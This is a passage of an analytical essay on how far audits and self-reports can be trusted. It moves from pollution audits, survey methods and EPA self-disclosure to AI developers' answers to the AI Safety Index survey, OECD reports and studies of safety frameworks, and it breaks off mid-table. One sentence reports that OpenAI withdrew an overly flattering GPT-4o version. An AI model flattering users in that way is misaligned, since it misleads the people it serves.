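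Audit findings can be out of date by the time they appear. Auditors worked on the IRS review from April 2024 to March 2026 and judged the inventory as it stood in June 2025. In February 2026, while commenting on a draft, the IRS published a new policy that specified when the rules applied to AI from contractors and AI used in law enforcement. An organisation's practices can also get worse after an audit. The IRS introduced quality reviews of its inventory entries in 2024 but suspended them in early 2025 after losing staff, so an audit in 2024 might have reached a more favourable conclusion.

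Much auditing consists of comparing one document with another. Homeland Security's inventory could satisfy the auditors without showing whether the department's tools worked well. A New York employer can post a faultless bias audit while its recruiters use the tool in ways the auditor never saw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool, and the employer chooses and pays the auditor whose results it posts. Compliance reviewers at AI developers also have to choose between reading documents and observing what staff do.

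Audits also depend on the cooperation of the organisations being audited. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, gained access to data at many federal agencies. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to find out whether that data had been protected. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the auditors. After 18 months, GAO could not say whether the public's data had been safe.

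## Experiments on what makes reports more truthful

New York employers choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring tools for bias, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. A favourable audit therefore doesn't show whether the tool was fair or the auditor was lenient. To measure the effect of this arrangement, researchers have to change it for some organisations, leave it alone for others, and check the audits against the truth in both groups. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this with industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

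### Auditors whom the plant does not choose

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, whose staff visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollutants in air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can withdraw the firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. Despite these safeguards, auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant.

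The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 240 of them the system stayed as it was. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes during 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
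- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the unchanged system, where the auditors had no warning. The shares below are approximate because they come from the study's regression estimates.

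| Readings within the legal limit | Plant chooses and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Excess reported by auditors | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the excess as the rate of false compliance reports, which was about 29% in the old system and 81% lower in the new one. Auditors in the old system also tended to invent unremarkable figures. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

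Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one, so better auditors signing up for the new system cannot explain the result. The firms were able to report accurately, and did so much more often when the plant was not paying them.

More truthful reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Part of this estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The reductions came mainly from plants far above the legal limit, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Gujarat's regulator reserves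 its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants studied. Plants with less to fear from an accurate report seem to have changed little.

Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, plants would still hire auditors known for leniency.

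Central assignment could work with a handful of named AI developers, or even one, because it doesn't require anonymity. A regulator could collect the fees, appoint the reviewers and send a second team to repeat part of their work. With a dozen developers, repeating a fifth of the tests at each company would make more sense than re-checking everything at two or three.

Finding enough qualified reviewers is the harder problem. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Probably far fewer organisations can test an AI model for dangerous capabilities, and some may hope for other work from the developers they review.

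Some promises would also be harder to re-check than others. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets as the auditors. A second team could likewise rerun a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, using the same version of the model, but it would have no instrument for measuring whether managers took the result seriously. Researchers also couldn't usefully repeat the Gujarat experiment with a dozen AI developers, because with six companies in each group they could detect only very large effects. The evidence for assigning AI reviewers centrally therefore has to come from other industries.

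### Hiding an answer behind a coin toss

Much of what managers know can't be measured by technical means, so researchers still have to ask them. One way to make admissions safer for them is randomised response, a technique dating from 1965 that mixes truthful answers with answers determined by chance.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 compliance managers whether their firm knowingly broke its own AI policy last year. Each manager tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads must say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails must answer truthfully. If 120 say "yes", about 100 of them did so because of the coin. That leaves 20 "yes" answers among the 100 or so managers who tossed tails, so about 20% of the firms broke their policy. If p is the share of firms that broke it and y is the share of "yes" answers:

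y = 0.5 + 0.5p, so p = 2y − 1

A single "yes" is weak evidence that a firm broke its policy, because only about one in three came from such a firm. About 40 of the 200 firms broke their policy, and all 40 of their managers said "yes", but so did 80 other managers only because they tossed heads.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 managers, the 95% confidence interval around the 20% runs from about 6% to 34%. Honest answers to a direct question would give an interval of about 14% to 26%. The coin method would need six times as many managers to match that precision.

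The method also fails if managers refuse to say "yes" when the coin toss requires it. Kraay and Murrell, in *Misunderestimating Corruption* (2016), found that many refused in a World Bank survey of Peruvian business owners and top managers, which had usable answers from 527 firms. When interviewers asked directly, 19% said that firms like theirs made informal payments to officials. The interviewers also asked ten coin-toss questions, and the researchers analysed the seven more sensitive ones, on subjects such as underpaying taxes and dismissing employees unfairly.

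Even if every manager were blameless, the coin alone should have produced "yes" answers about half the time, but the actual rates ranged from 32% to 42%. About 14% of respondents answered "no" to all seven questions, which requires seven tails in a row and should happen to fewer than 1% of people. Many managers had evidently tossed heads and still would not answer "yes", even though doing so admitted nothing. This is a strong form of social desirability bias.

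Kraay and Murrell used the missing "yes" answers to estimate how much evasion the direct question had suffered. In their model, 56% of the Peruvian respondents were evasive, and these people falsely said "no" about three-quarters of the time when they should have said "yes". The model puts involvement in bribery at 90% among evasive respondents and 17% among candid ones, so the overall rate is:

0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.17 ≈ 0.58

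That is three times the 19% who admitted it directly. The estimate is rough, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 91%, though even the bottom of that interval is above 19%. It also assumes that a given type of respondent is as likely to be guilty of bribery as of each of the other acts.

Researchers have no standard correction to apply to surveys about AI. When Kraay and Murrell applied the model to household surveys in nine Asian countries, the adjusted rate of experience with bribery averaged 1.7 times the reported rate, but the ratio was 1.2 in Indonesia and more than 2 in India and Pakistan. They also cite a review of studies with verifiable answers, which found that evasion was 90% as common under randomised response as under ordinary face-to-face questioning. The coin-toss questions are therefore more useful for detecting evasive respondents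 than for getting them to answer frankly.

Randomised response would be useless for comparing a handful of AI developers. If twelve companies each tossed one coin and followed the instructions, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 55 percentage points, and it would not identify which companies had broken their promises. A researcher could instead question several hundred employees of one developer, and the coin tosses would protect each person's answer. But if 10% reported seeing colleagues skip a required safety test, they might all have seen the same incident. Employees might also worry about damaging their employer, because the method would not hide the company's name.

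### Asking managers to describe rather than judge

The World Management Survey makes respondents less tempted to give flattering answers by not revealing which answers would make them look good. *Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom, Genakos and colleagues, 2012) describes the method, which had by then been used at more than 10,000 organisations in 20 countries. Interviewers telephoned people such as plant managers and head teachers for about 45 minutes and scored 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

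The interviewers asked open questions such as "Tell me how you monitor your production process", whereas an ordinary questionnaire might ask whether the plant monitors production daily. They then asked which measures the manager used, and what a visitor walking round the factory could learn about how each person was performing. A plant that tracked results haphazardly scored 1, while one that tracked them continuously and displayed them to all staff scored 5.

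Bloom and colleagues call the method double-blind. The managers knew the interview was about management but not that anyone was scoring them. The interviewers, mostly business students, knew each organisation's name, telephone number and industry but nothing about its results, so they could not score it highly just because it was successful.

The scores were fairly consistent:

- When a second person listened in and scored the same interview, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89.
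- In 222 firms, a different interviewer questioned a manager at another plant, and the correlation was 0.51. Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between plants.
- At 23 British aerospace firms, a researcher visited the factories and questioned up to three more people at each. The correlation between his scores and the telephone scores was again 0.89.

The scores also correlated with results that the researchers obtained separately from company accounts. Firms scoring one point higher had about 69% higher sales per employee, or about 26% higher after adjustment for country, industry, capital and education. This does not prove that better management caused the higher sales. Managers of successful firms may also have described their practices more generously, because they knew their firms' results even though the interviewers did not.

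At the end of an earlier round of more than 4,000 interviews, the interviewers asked managers to rate the overall management of their firm from 1 to 5, leaving out their own performance. *Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues, 2007) reports that these ratings were not well correlated with either the interview scores or the firm's performance. This was true in every region, and in well-managed and badly managed firms alike. Interviewers could turn managers' descriptions of their firms into informative scores, but the same managers' own ratings were of little use. The researchers suspect that most firms never compare their practices with anyone else's.

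Managers judge some things about their firms accurately. *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a British survey of more than 20,000 firms, that better-managed firms forecast their own turnover and the country's economic growth more accurately, and that their managers knew this. A plausible reason managers are better at forecasting than at rating their firm's management is that they eventually see whether a forecast was right, while their opinion of the management may never be tested.

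Surveys of AI rules could replace "How well do your staff follow the policy?" with a request to describe what happened the last time someone wanted to use a new tool. If an official has no example to give, that is also informative. Open interviews are more expensive, though. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016), in *International Data on Measuring Management Practices*, budgeted $400–500 for each one, while a tick-box questionnaire they designed with the US Census Bureau cost about $35 per response. They judge the interviews to be more accurate because interviewers can probe and ask for examples. However, nobody randomly assigned managers to one format or the other, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

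The cost would hardly matter for a dozen AI developers, but keeping the interviews blind would be nearly impossible. Any competent interviewer would already have opinions about the companies, and the companies' staff would assume that someone was judging them. After the first round, staff could learn the scoring scheme and rehearse their answers. Interviewers could still ask for examples and question several employees separately. Someone else could score the transcripts with the names removed, although a description of a well-known model might reveal which company it was.

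### Companies that report their own violations

When a company tells a regulator that it has broken the law, its administrators are also reporting on themselves, against the company's apparent interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged such reports since 1995 through its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the penalty if a facility promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

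The final version of that research, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that firms which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their legal compliance and environmental performance. This is good evidence in favour of self-report, because the firms' later conduct was consistent with what they had promised.

Part of the improvement in compliance may not be real, because regulators paid less attention to firms that had disclosed violations, and inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even if nothing has changed. The environmental results are harder to explain this way. Toffel and Short report in a 2008 version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that abnormal events resulting in toxic pollution declined at these firms' facilities, and such events happen whether or not an inspector is there. But the companies chose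 whether to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A new manager, for example, might have both disclosed the old violations and repaired the equipment. This hardly matters to a regulator deciding whom to trust, since disclosure would still help identify firms that were improving.

The 2008 analysis found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean past records but none among those with worse records. A summary of the research, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), concludes that disclosure can separate "great" facilities from "good" ones but cannot show that a bad one has reformed.

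Companies may also choose which violations to confess. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. Those that came forward were more often large, and they tended to disclose reporting violations rather than more serious breaches of emissions limits or permits. The paper found no evidence that inspections encourage disclosure. However, Toffel and Short's earlier work found that facilities were more likely to confess after a recent inspection or prosecution. It is therefore unclear how much voluntary disclosure depends on the fear of being caught.

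Voluntary disclosure could work with a single named AI developer. If a company admits that it released a model before finishing a promised test, outsiders can be fairly sure that it did, and that someone inside was checking. Silence is much harder to interpret, because a developer that admits three missed tests may have better internal checks than one that admits none. If regulators or journalists only counted admissions, they would give companies a reason to stop looking for missed tests. The EPA could offer to waive penalties because it had the power to impose them, and it also had years of inspection records showing which facilities had been complying before they disclosed violations. Most AI developers' safety frameworks are too recent for outsiders to have a comparable record.

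## What AI developers answer when a survey asks them

Outsiders have few inspection records for AI developers, but they have some of the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology, grades developers on safety about twice a year and surveys them beforehand. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute emailed 35 questions to nine companies in April 2026 and published the results in July. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

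This survey is the closest counterpart to a survey of school or hospital administrators, because someone answers for a whole organisation, mostly by ticking boxes. The questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing before a release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety frameworks. But there are too few companies for percentages to conceal any one company's answers, and the institute publishes every reply under the company's name.

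In October 2025 the institute also issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It then made endorsing the statement one of the index's indicators, so it grades companies partly on whether they back its own campaign. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, argued in Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence have no plan for managing it safely. Companies may well see the survey as coming from a critic and answer warily. But the institute prints the replies in full, so readers who distrust its grades can read what the companies wrote.

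### How a reply becomes part of a grade

The institute's staff combine the replies with public documents, news reports and test results, and organize them on grading sheets under 37 indicators in six domains. In 2026 seven outside experts received the sheets and the survey replies. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

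The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, so nobody can calculate how much a particular answer counted. The answer about implementing a safety framework appears under "Information Sharing", beside a note on whether the company signed a set of international commitments. Grades in the separate "Safety Frameworks" domain depend mostly on what the published frameworks contain.

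Replying to the survey is also an indicator, so a company can earn credit regardless of what it answers. The credit is probably small, since Z.ai replied and scored 0.88 overall, while Alibaba Cloud did not reply and scored 0.87, although the two companies differed in other ways.

### The question about implementation

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The survey asks those companies, and any others trying to do the same: "Which of the levels below best describes the status of your Safety Framework?" They are to choose the highest level that accurately describes their situation:

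1. The company has not yet published an official framework.
2. It has published one, with "implementation in progress".
3. The framework is "substantially implemented", meaning that most of its "discrete policies, processes, or technical safeguards" are fully in operation. A company choosing this level should say which elements are missing and when it expects to implement them.
4. The framework is "fully implemented", meaning that all of those elements are in operation.

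The institute asked the same question in both of its 2025 editions, which makes it possible to follow a company's answers over a year.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In progress | In progress | In progress |
| Anthropic | No reply | Substantially | Substantially |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Question left blank | Fully |
| Meta | No reply | No reply | Substantially |
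| xAI | In progress | Substantially | No reply |
| Z.ai | In progress | In progress | No framework published |

Z.ai's first two answers are the only ones in the table that an outsider could easily disprove, and they appear to have been wrong. In July 2025 the company, then called Zhipu AI, replied that it had published a framework and was implementing it. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) printed that reply and also urged the company to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. Z.ai gave the same answer in the autumn, and the index's December edition recorded it on the grading sheet with a warning that no public framework could be found online. The institute omitted the warning from a web version of the sheet, so a reader there would have taken the claim as established fact. In 2026 Z.ai answered that it had published no framework, which agrees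 with the institute's finding.

Z.ai may have exaggerated in 2025, but the wording of the question could also explain its answer. Every level above the first combines two claims, that a framework is public and that the company is carrying it out. A company carrying out an unpublished framework would have no accurate option, and might choose "in progress" because half of it was true. Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question and usually split it in two.

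The levels also don't let a company report that it has published a framework but implemented none of it. Such a company would presumably choose "in progress", as would one with nearly half of its safeguards running. "Substantially" covers everything from just over half of the safeguards to all but one.

### The missing parts that nobody named

In the survey's two latest editions, companies chose "substantially implemented" four times (Anthropic twice, xAI and Meta once each). The option's standard wording includes a request to list the missing elements. All four published replies consist of that wording alone, with no elements listed.

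The most useful part of the answer would have been a list of which promises the company had kept and which it had not. If a company wrote that its emergency shutdown procedure was not yet working and would be ready in September, an outsider could ask about it in October. Without a list, a claim to have "substantially" kept the promises is hard to disprove, because the company never says which ones it counts as kept.

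The companies may have had good reasons for leaving the list out. The instructions prohibit sharing confidential information, and a company that has not finished protecting its models against theft would be unwise to disclose that publicly. A lawyer might also object to publishing a list of unkept promises, particularly now that California requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. But a company could have named some gaps without helping an attacker, or at least said how many there were.

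The institute's 2026 grading sheet does not always match the companies' survey replies. It lists Google DeepMind's framework as "in progress", but the company's reply in the survey appendix is "fully implemented", so anyone who quotes the sheet alone would misreport that answer. It also lists xAI's framework as "in progress", although xAI sent no reply that year and had said "substantially" in its last one. The sheet attributes Anthropic's status to the company's survey response but gives Meta's as if it were a finding. The experts received the replies as well as the sheet, so they could have noticed the differences.

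Even correct counts can mislead, because the percentage depends on which companies are included in the total. In 2026, three companies reported that most or all of their framework was in operation. They make up 75% of the four companies that had a published framework and replied, 60% of the five that had a published framework, and 33% of the nine in the index. A journalist could report any of these percentages as the share of "leading AI companies".

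### Why "fully" may not mean more than "in progress"

In 2026, Google DeepMind gave the highest possible answer and OpenAI gave the lowest available to a company with a published framework. This may not mean that Google DeepMind was further ahead, because the company explained that it had in operation everything required "by the policy and the risks we have detected".

Safety frameworks consist largely of "if-then" commitments, and Google DeepMind's wording suggests that it leaves out any safeguard whose condition has not yet arisen. Suppose that a framework describes N safeguards, that the company's models have so far triggered D of them, and that R of those are running. There are then two reasonable ways to measure implementation:

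share of what is due now = R / D

share of everything in the framework = R / N

If a company's framework describes 20 safeguards, and the eight that are due are all running, the company is running 100% of the safeguards due and 40% of those described. It could honestly answer "fully" on the first measure and "in progress" on the second.

OpenAI's framework contains parts that are not yet due. In its July 2025 reply to another question, the company wrote that models with "Critical" capabilities would need additional safeguards, that it had no such models, and that it expected to revise the framework before it did. In its next reply, it explained its answer of "in progress" by citing the safeguards against high biological and chemical risk that it had first deployed that July with ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI may therefore have been counting the whole framework while Google DeepMind counted only what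 was due, or OpenAI may really have been behind. The 2026 replies do not show which explanation is right, because OpenAI ticked the box without adding a comment.

A company's answer also depends on the length of its framework. A company that keeps 30 of its 40 promises can answer no higher than "substantially", while one that keeps all ten of its promises can answer "fully" with a third as many safeguards in operation. The survey's levels depend on counting safeguards, which is a crude measure because one good safeguard may be worth several weak ones.

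A company can also raise the share of its framework that it has implemented by deleting a promise it has not kept, while adding an ambitious new promise lowers that share. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind was also reporting on version 3.1 of its framework, which it described as recently published. OpenAI's three identical answers of "in progress" are equally hard to interpret, because the company could have made a great deal of progress between them or none.

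For the quality of their frameworks in 2026, the experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They did not rank the companies by their survey answers. The grades largely concern the text of the frameworks, so they don't test whether the answers about implementation were true.

### Answers written by a company

AI developers receive a link to the survey, which they can pass among colleagues and complete over several sittings, whereas a school principal on the telephone has to answer at once from memory. This should make the developers' answers better informed, since the person who knows about whistleblowing can answer one part and the person who runs safety tests another. It also gives lawyers and press officers time to edit the answers. The institute does not name who answered, so readers cannot tell whether a claim comes from an engineer who has seen a safeguard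 working or from someone who has read about it in the framework.

OpenAI's replies show signs of careful editing. The survey lists five emergency measures and asks which a company has in place, including a test of withdrawing a model worldwide and a full live drill, each within the last 12 months. OpenAI ticked none of the five in any edition. It chose "other" and wrote several paragraphs about its plans and abilities, which it reused with small changes. In 2025 it said that it had withdrawn an overly flattering version of its GPT-4o model "within the last year". In 2026 it changed this to "last year". Someone had evidently checked that the sentence was still true, and the withdrawal was real and public. But the three replies do not show whether OpenAI had ever held a live drill.

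Undefined terms also let companies choose how to read a question. One question asks whether the company released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through its final safety tests. Google DeepMind ticked the answer that it had made further changes and had described them all in the model's documentation. Its comment below said that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and that the summary published with that model did not mention them. It added that it regarded the previous model, 3.0 Pro, as its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its framework, and that a fuller report on that model did match the ticked answer. The answer was wrong if "latest flagship" means 3.1 Pro, but may have been right if it means 3.0 Pro. Google DeepMind deserves credit for explaining this, since readers could not have learned it from the ticked answer alone.

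The same passage about Gemini also appears in the appendix as OpenAI's answer, almost certainly through a copying error. The error is easy to spot because OpenAI would not describe Google's models as its own. An error in a yes-or-no answer would be much harder to notice.

### Answers without evidence

The survey invites companies to supply links but requires no proof, and companies may skip questions. Without auditors like those who visited the Minnesota clinics, readers can usually only look for contradictions between a company's answers.

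Two of Z.ai's 2026 survey answers appear to conflict. The company said it had published no safety framework, but also that it had a formal, written policy of telling a regulator whenever a model exceeded the level of risk deemed unacceptable under its "own safety framework". Both answers can be true if Z.ai has an unpublished framework or was thinking of duties under Chinese law, but not if it has no framework of any kind.

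Z.ai's answers about controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in all areas, changed between editions of the survey. In July 2025 the company said it had an internal plan for keeping such a system safe. In December it said it had no plan but was working on one, and in 2026 it again said it had an internal plan. It may have abandoned one plan and written another within a year, but it seems at least as likely that a different employee answered or that someone took a stricter view of what counts as a "plan". The American principals who answered the same questionnaire twice were similarly inconsistent.

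### What candour can cost

In July 2025 xAI answered several questions unusually frankly. It reported the equivalent of four full-time safety research staff, no formal risk-management requirements for using its models internally, and no policy of notifying the authorities about a dangerous model. The experts gave xAI a D overall in that edition. In the next edition xAI apparently left the question about its safety staff blank, and in 2026 it did not reply to the survey.

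xAI has not said why it stopped replying, and its low grade may not have been the reason. The D may have owed more to the company's published record than to its answers. But the survey does seem to expose candid companies to criticism that silent ones escape. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that outside safety tests had finished only after many teams within the company were already using the model. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess such risks before broad internal use. It made no such recommendation to Google DeepMind, which had left that question blank. OpenAI also admitted that it had no written policy of notifying outside bodies when a model exceeds its unacceptable level of risk, and the institute made a recommendation about that too.

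The penalty was evidently not severe, because OpenAI still came first in the domain that covers risk assessment, and a recommendation may do a company little harm. Still, a public relations officer who compared the 2026 recommendations with the survey replies could reasonably advise their company to leave the awkward questions blank next time.

Participation has nevertheless grown. Three of seven companies replied in July 2025, five of eight that December and five of nine in 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December results, called the five replies "a win for transparency". They did increase transparency, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not replied before and their answers contained details that were not otherwise public. But the group of respondents changes between editions, as it did in 2026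 when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Comparing the average answers from July and December 2025 would therefore partly measure who had replied.

### What the institute can verify

The institute states in the 2026 index that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It adds that companies control what they disclose, so outsiders struggle to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about good ones.

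It also reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, readers have reason to be cautious about the survey replies too, because the same companies wrote them. Some replies may be accurate, but the institute can tell which only where a claim concerns something public, such as the existence of Z.ai's framework, or where a release appears to conflict with a company's own promises.

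### Reports to the OECD

Two other well-known instruments rely heavily on what developers say about themselves. One is a voluntary reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched in February 2025. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, an agreement among the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Organisations that develop advanced AI complete a long questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, including how they assess risks, protect their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full.

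Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each submitted a substantial report, according to the 2026 index. Meta, xAI and Mistral have not, although all three are based in G7 countries. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are based outside the G7, have not either.

The questions are much more open than the institute's, and ask each organisation to describe its practices in its own words. Google's answers took 28 pages. The World Management Survey also asks open questions, but here nobody follows up by asking for examples or scores the answers. A company can describe its policy accurately and at length without saying how often staff follow it.

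The institute says these reports are valuable because publication puts a company's reputation at stake and exposes it to outside scrutiny. That makes readers the main check on the reports' accuracy. Readers can compare a report with the company's other publications, but the comparison is of limited use. Google's report describes its Frontier Safety Framework largely by summarising it, including the "Critical Capability Levels" at which the company promises to act, so the two will agree whether or not Google's staff follow the framework. The report also describes version 2.0 of the framework, while Google's 2026 survey reply concerns version 3.1, so even an accurate report can soon be out of date.

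### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, from the data used in training to the effects on users. For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers gathered public information themselves. For the second, in May 2024, they asked developers to submit reports, which often contained previously unpublished information. In the third, published in December 2025, the average score fell from 58 to 40. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall does not mean that every developer had become more secretive.

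The Stanford researchers decide whether each disclosure is specific enough to earn a point, which is more checking than the OECD framework appears to involve. But they are scoring disclosure, and they usually cannot inspect the training data or internal records behind it. A developer that clearly describes weak safeguards could therefore score higher than one that keeps quiet about strong safeguards.

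A company that does well on all three instruments has therefore not passed three independent tests. The institute's own index includes submitting an OECD report as an indicator, so a company can get credit twice for the same self-description.

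## What the public record shows about developers' promises

Outsiders can also judge AI developers without surveying them, by comparing what a company promised with what it later published or released. Safety frameworks, test results and release dates are public, so a company cannot avoid this comparison by leaving a survey question blank. The method still depends partly on self-report, because the companies write most of the documents.

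### Scores for text and scores for conduct

Two studies published in 2025 gave AI companies percentage scores, but only the study of promises to the White House examined the companies' conduct. A reader could easily mistake the other study's scores for a measure of how well the companies keep their promises.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

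The 18% does not measure how many of their promises companies keep. A company could ignore an excellent framework or fully follow a poor one, and Stelling and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

The scores help show which promises an outsider could check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and never pauses, nobody can show that it broke its promise. Companies with vague frameworks will therefore tend to have few provable breaches.

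Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied a different set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model.

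The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (4 of 30).

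The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models that produce either, and received full marks because they had nothing to label. The other eight averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9% in one place, which cannot be right. No company met all three indicators, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

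### Why silence counts as failure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that they found it had broken one. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept a promise without saying so publicly. They count silence as non-fulfilment because the commitments were public and prominent, the companies had spoken in favour of transparency, and any company could raise its score by publishing more.

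That is a reasonable way to grade accountability, but it means the 53% is the share of indicators for which companies had published adequate evidence. The share they had actually met could be higher.

Silence is stronger evidence of inaction on some subjects than on others. A company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, but a reward for outsiders who report flaws in its models works only if they know about it. Most of the eight companies that scored zero on the commitment to encourage such reports therefore probably had no adequate scheme.

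The researchers may also have awarded points too generously, because they relied on the companies' own documents and used no journalism, leaks or outside tests. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true figure could therefore be below 53% as well as above it.

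### Promises that change after publication

A score or survey answer describes a framework on a particular date, and developers often revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how much of this change a reader could learn about from the developers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them.

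A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, while renumbering a paragraph was not. Zhu compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, and these eight contained 392 material changes.

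| What the developer's account revealed | Example from Zhu | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | Meta's changelog stated that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" | 140 (36%) |
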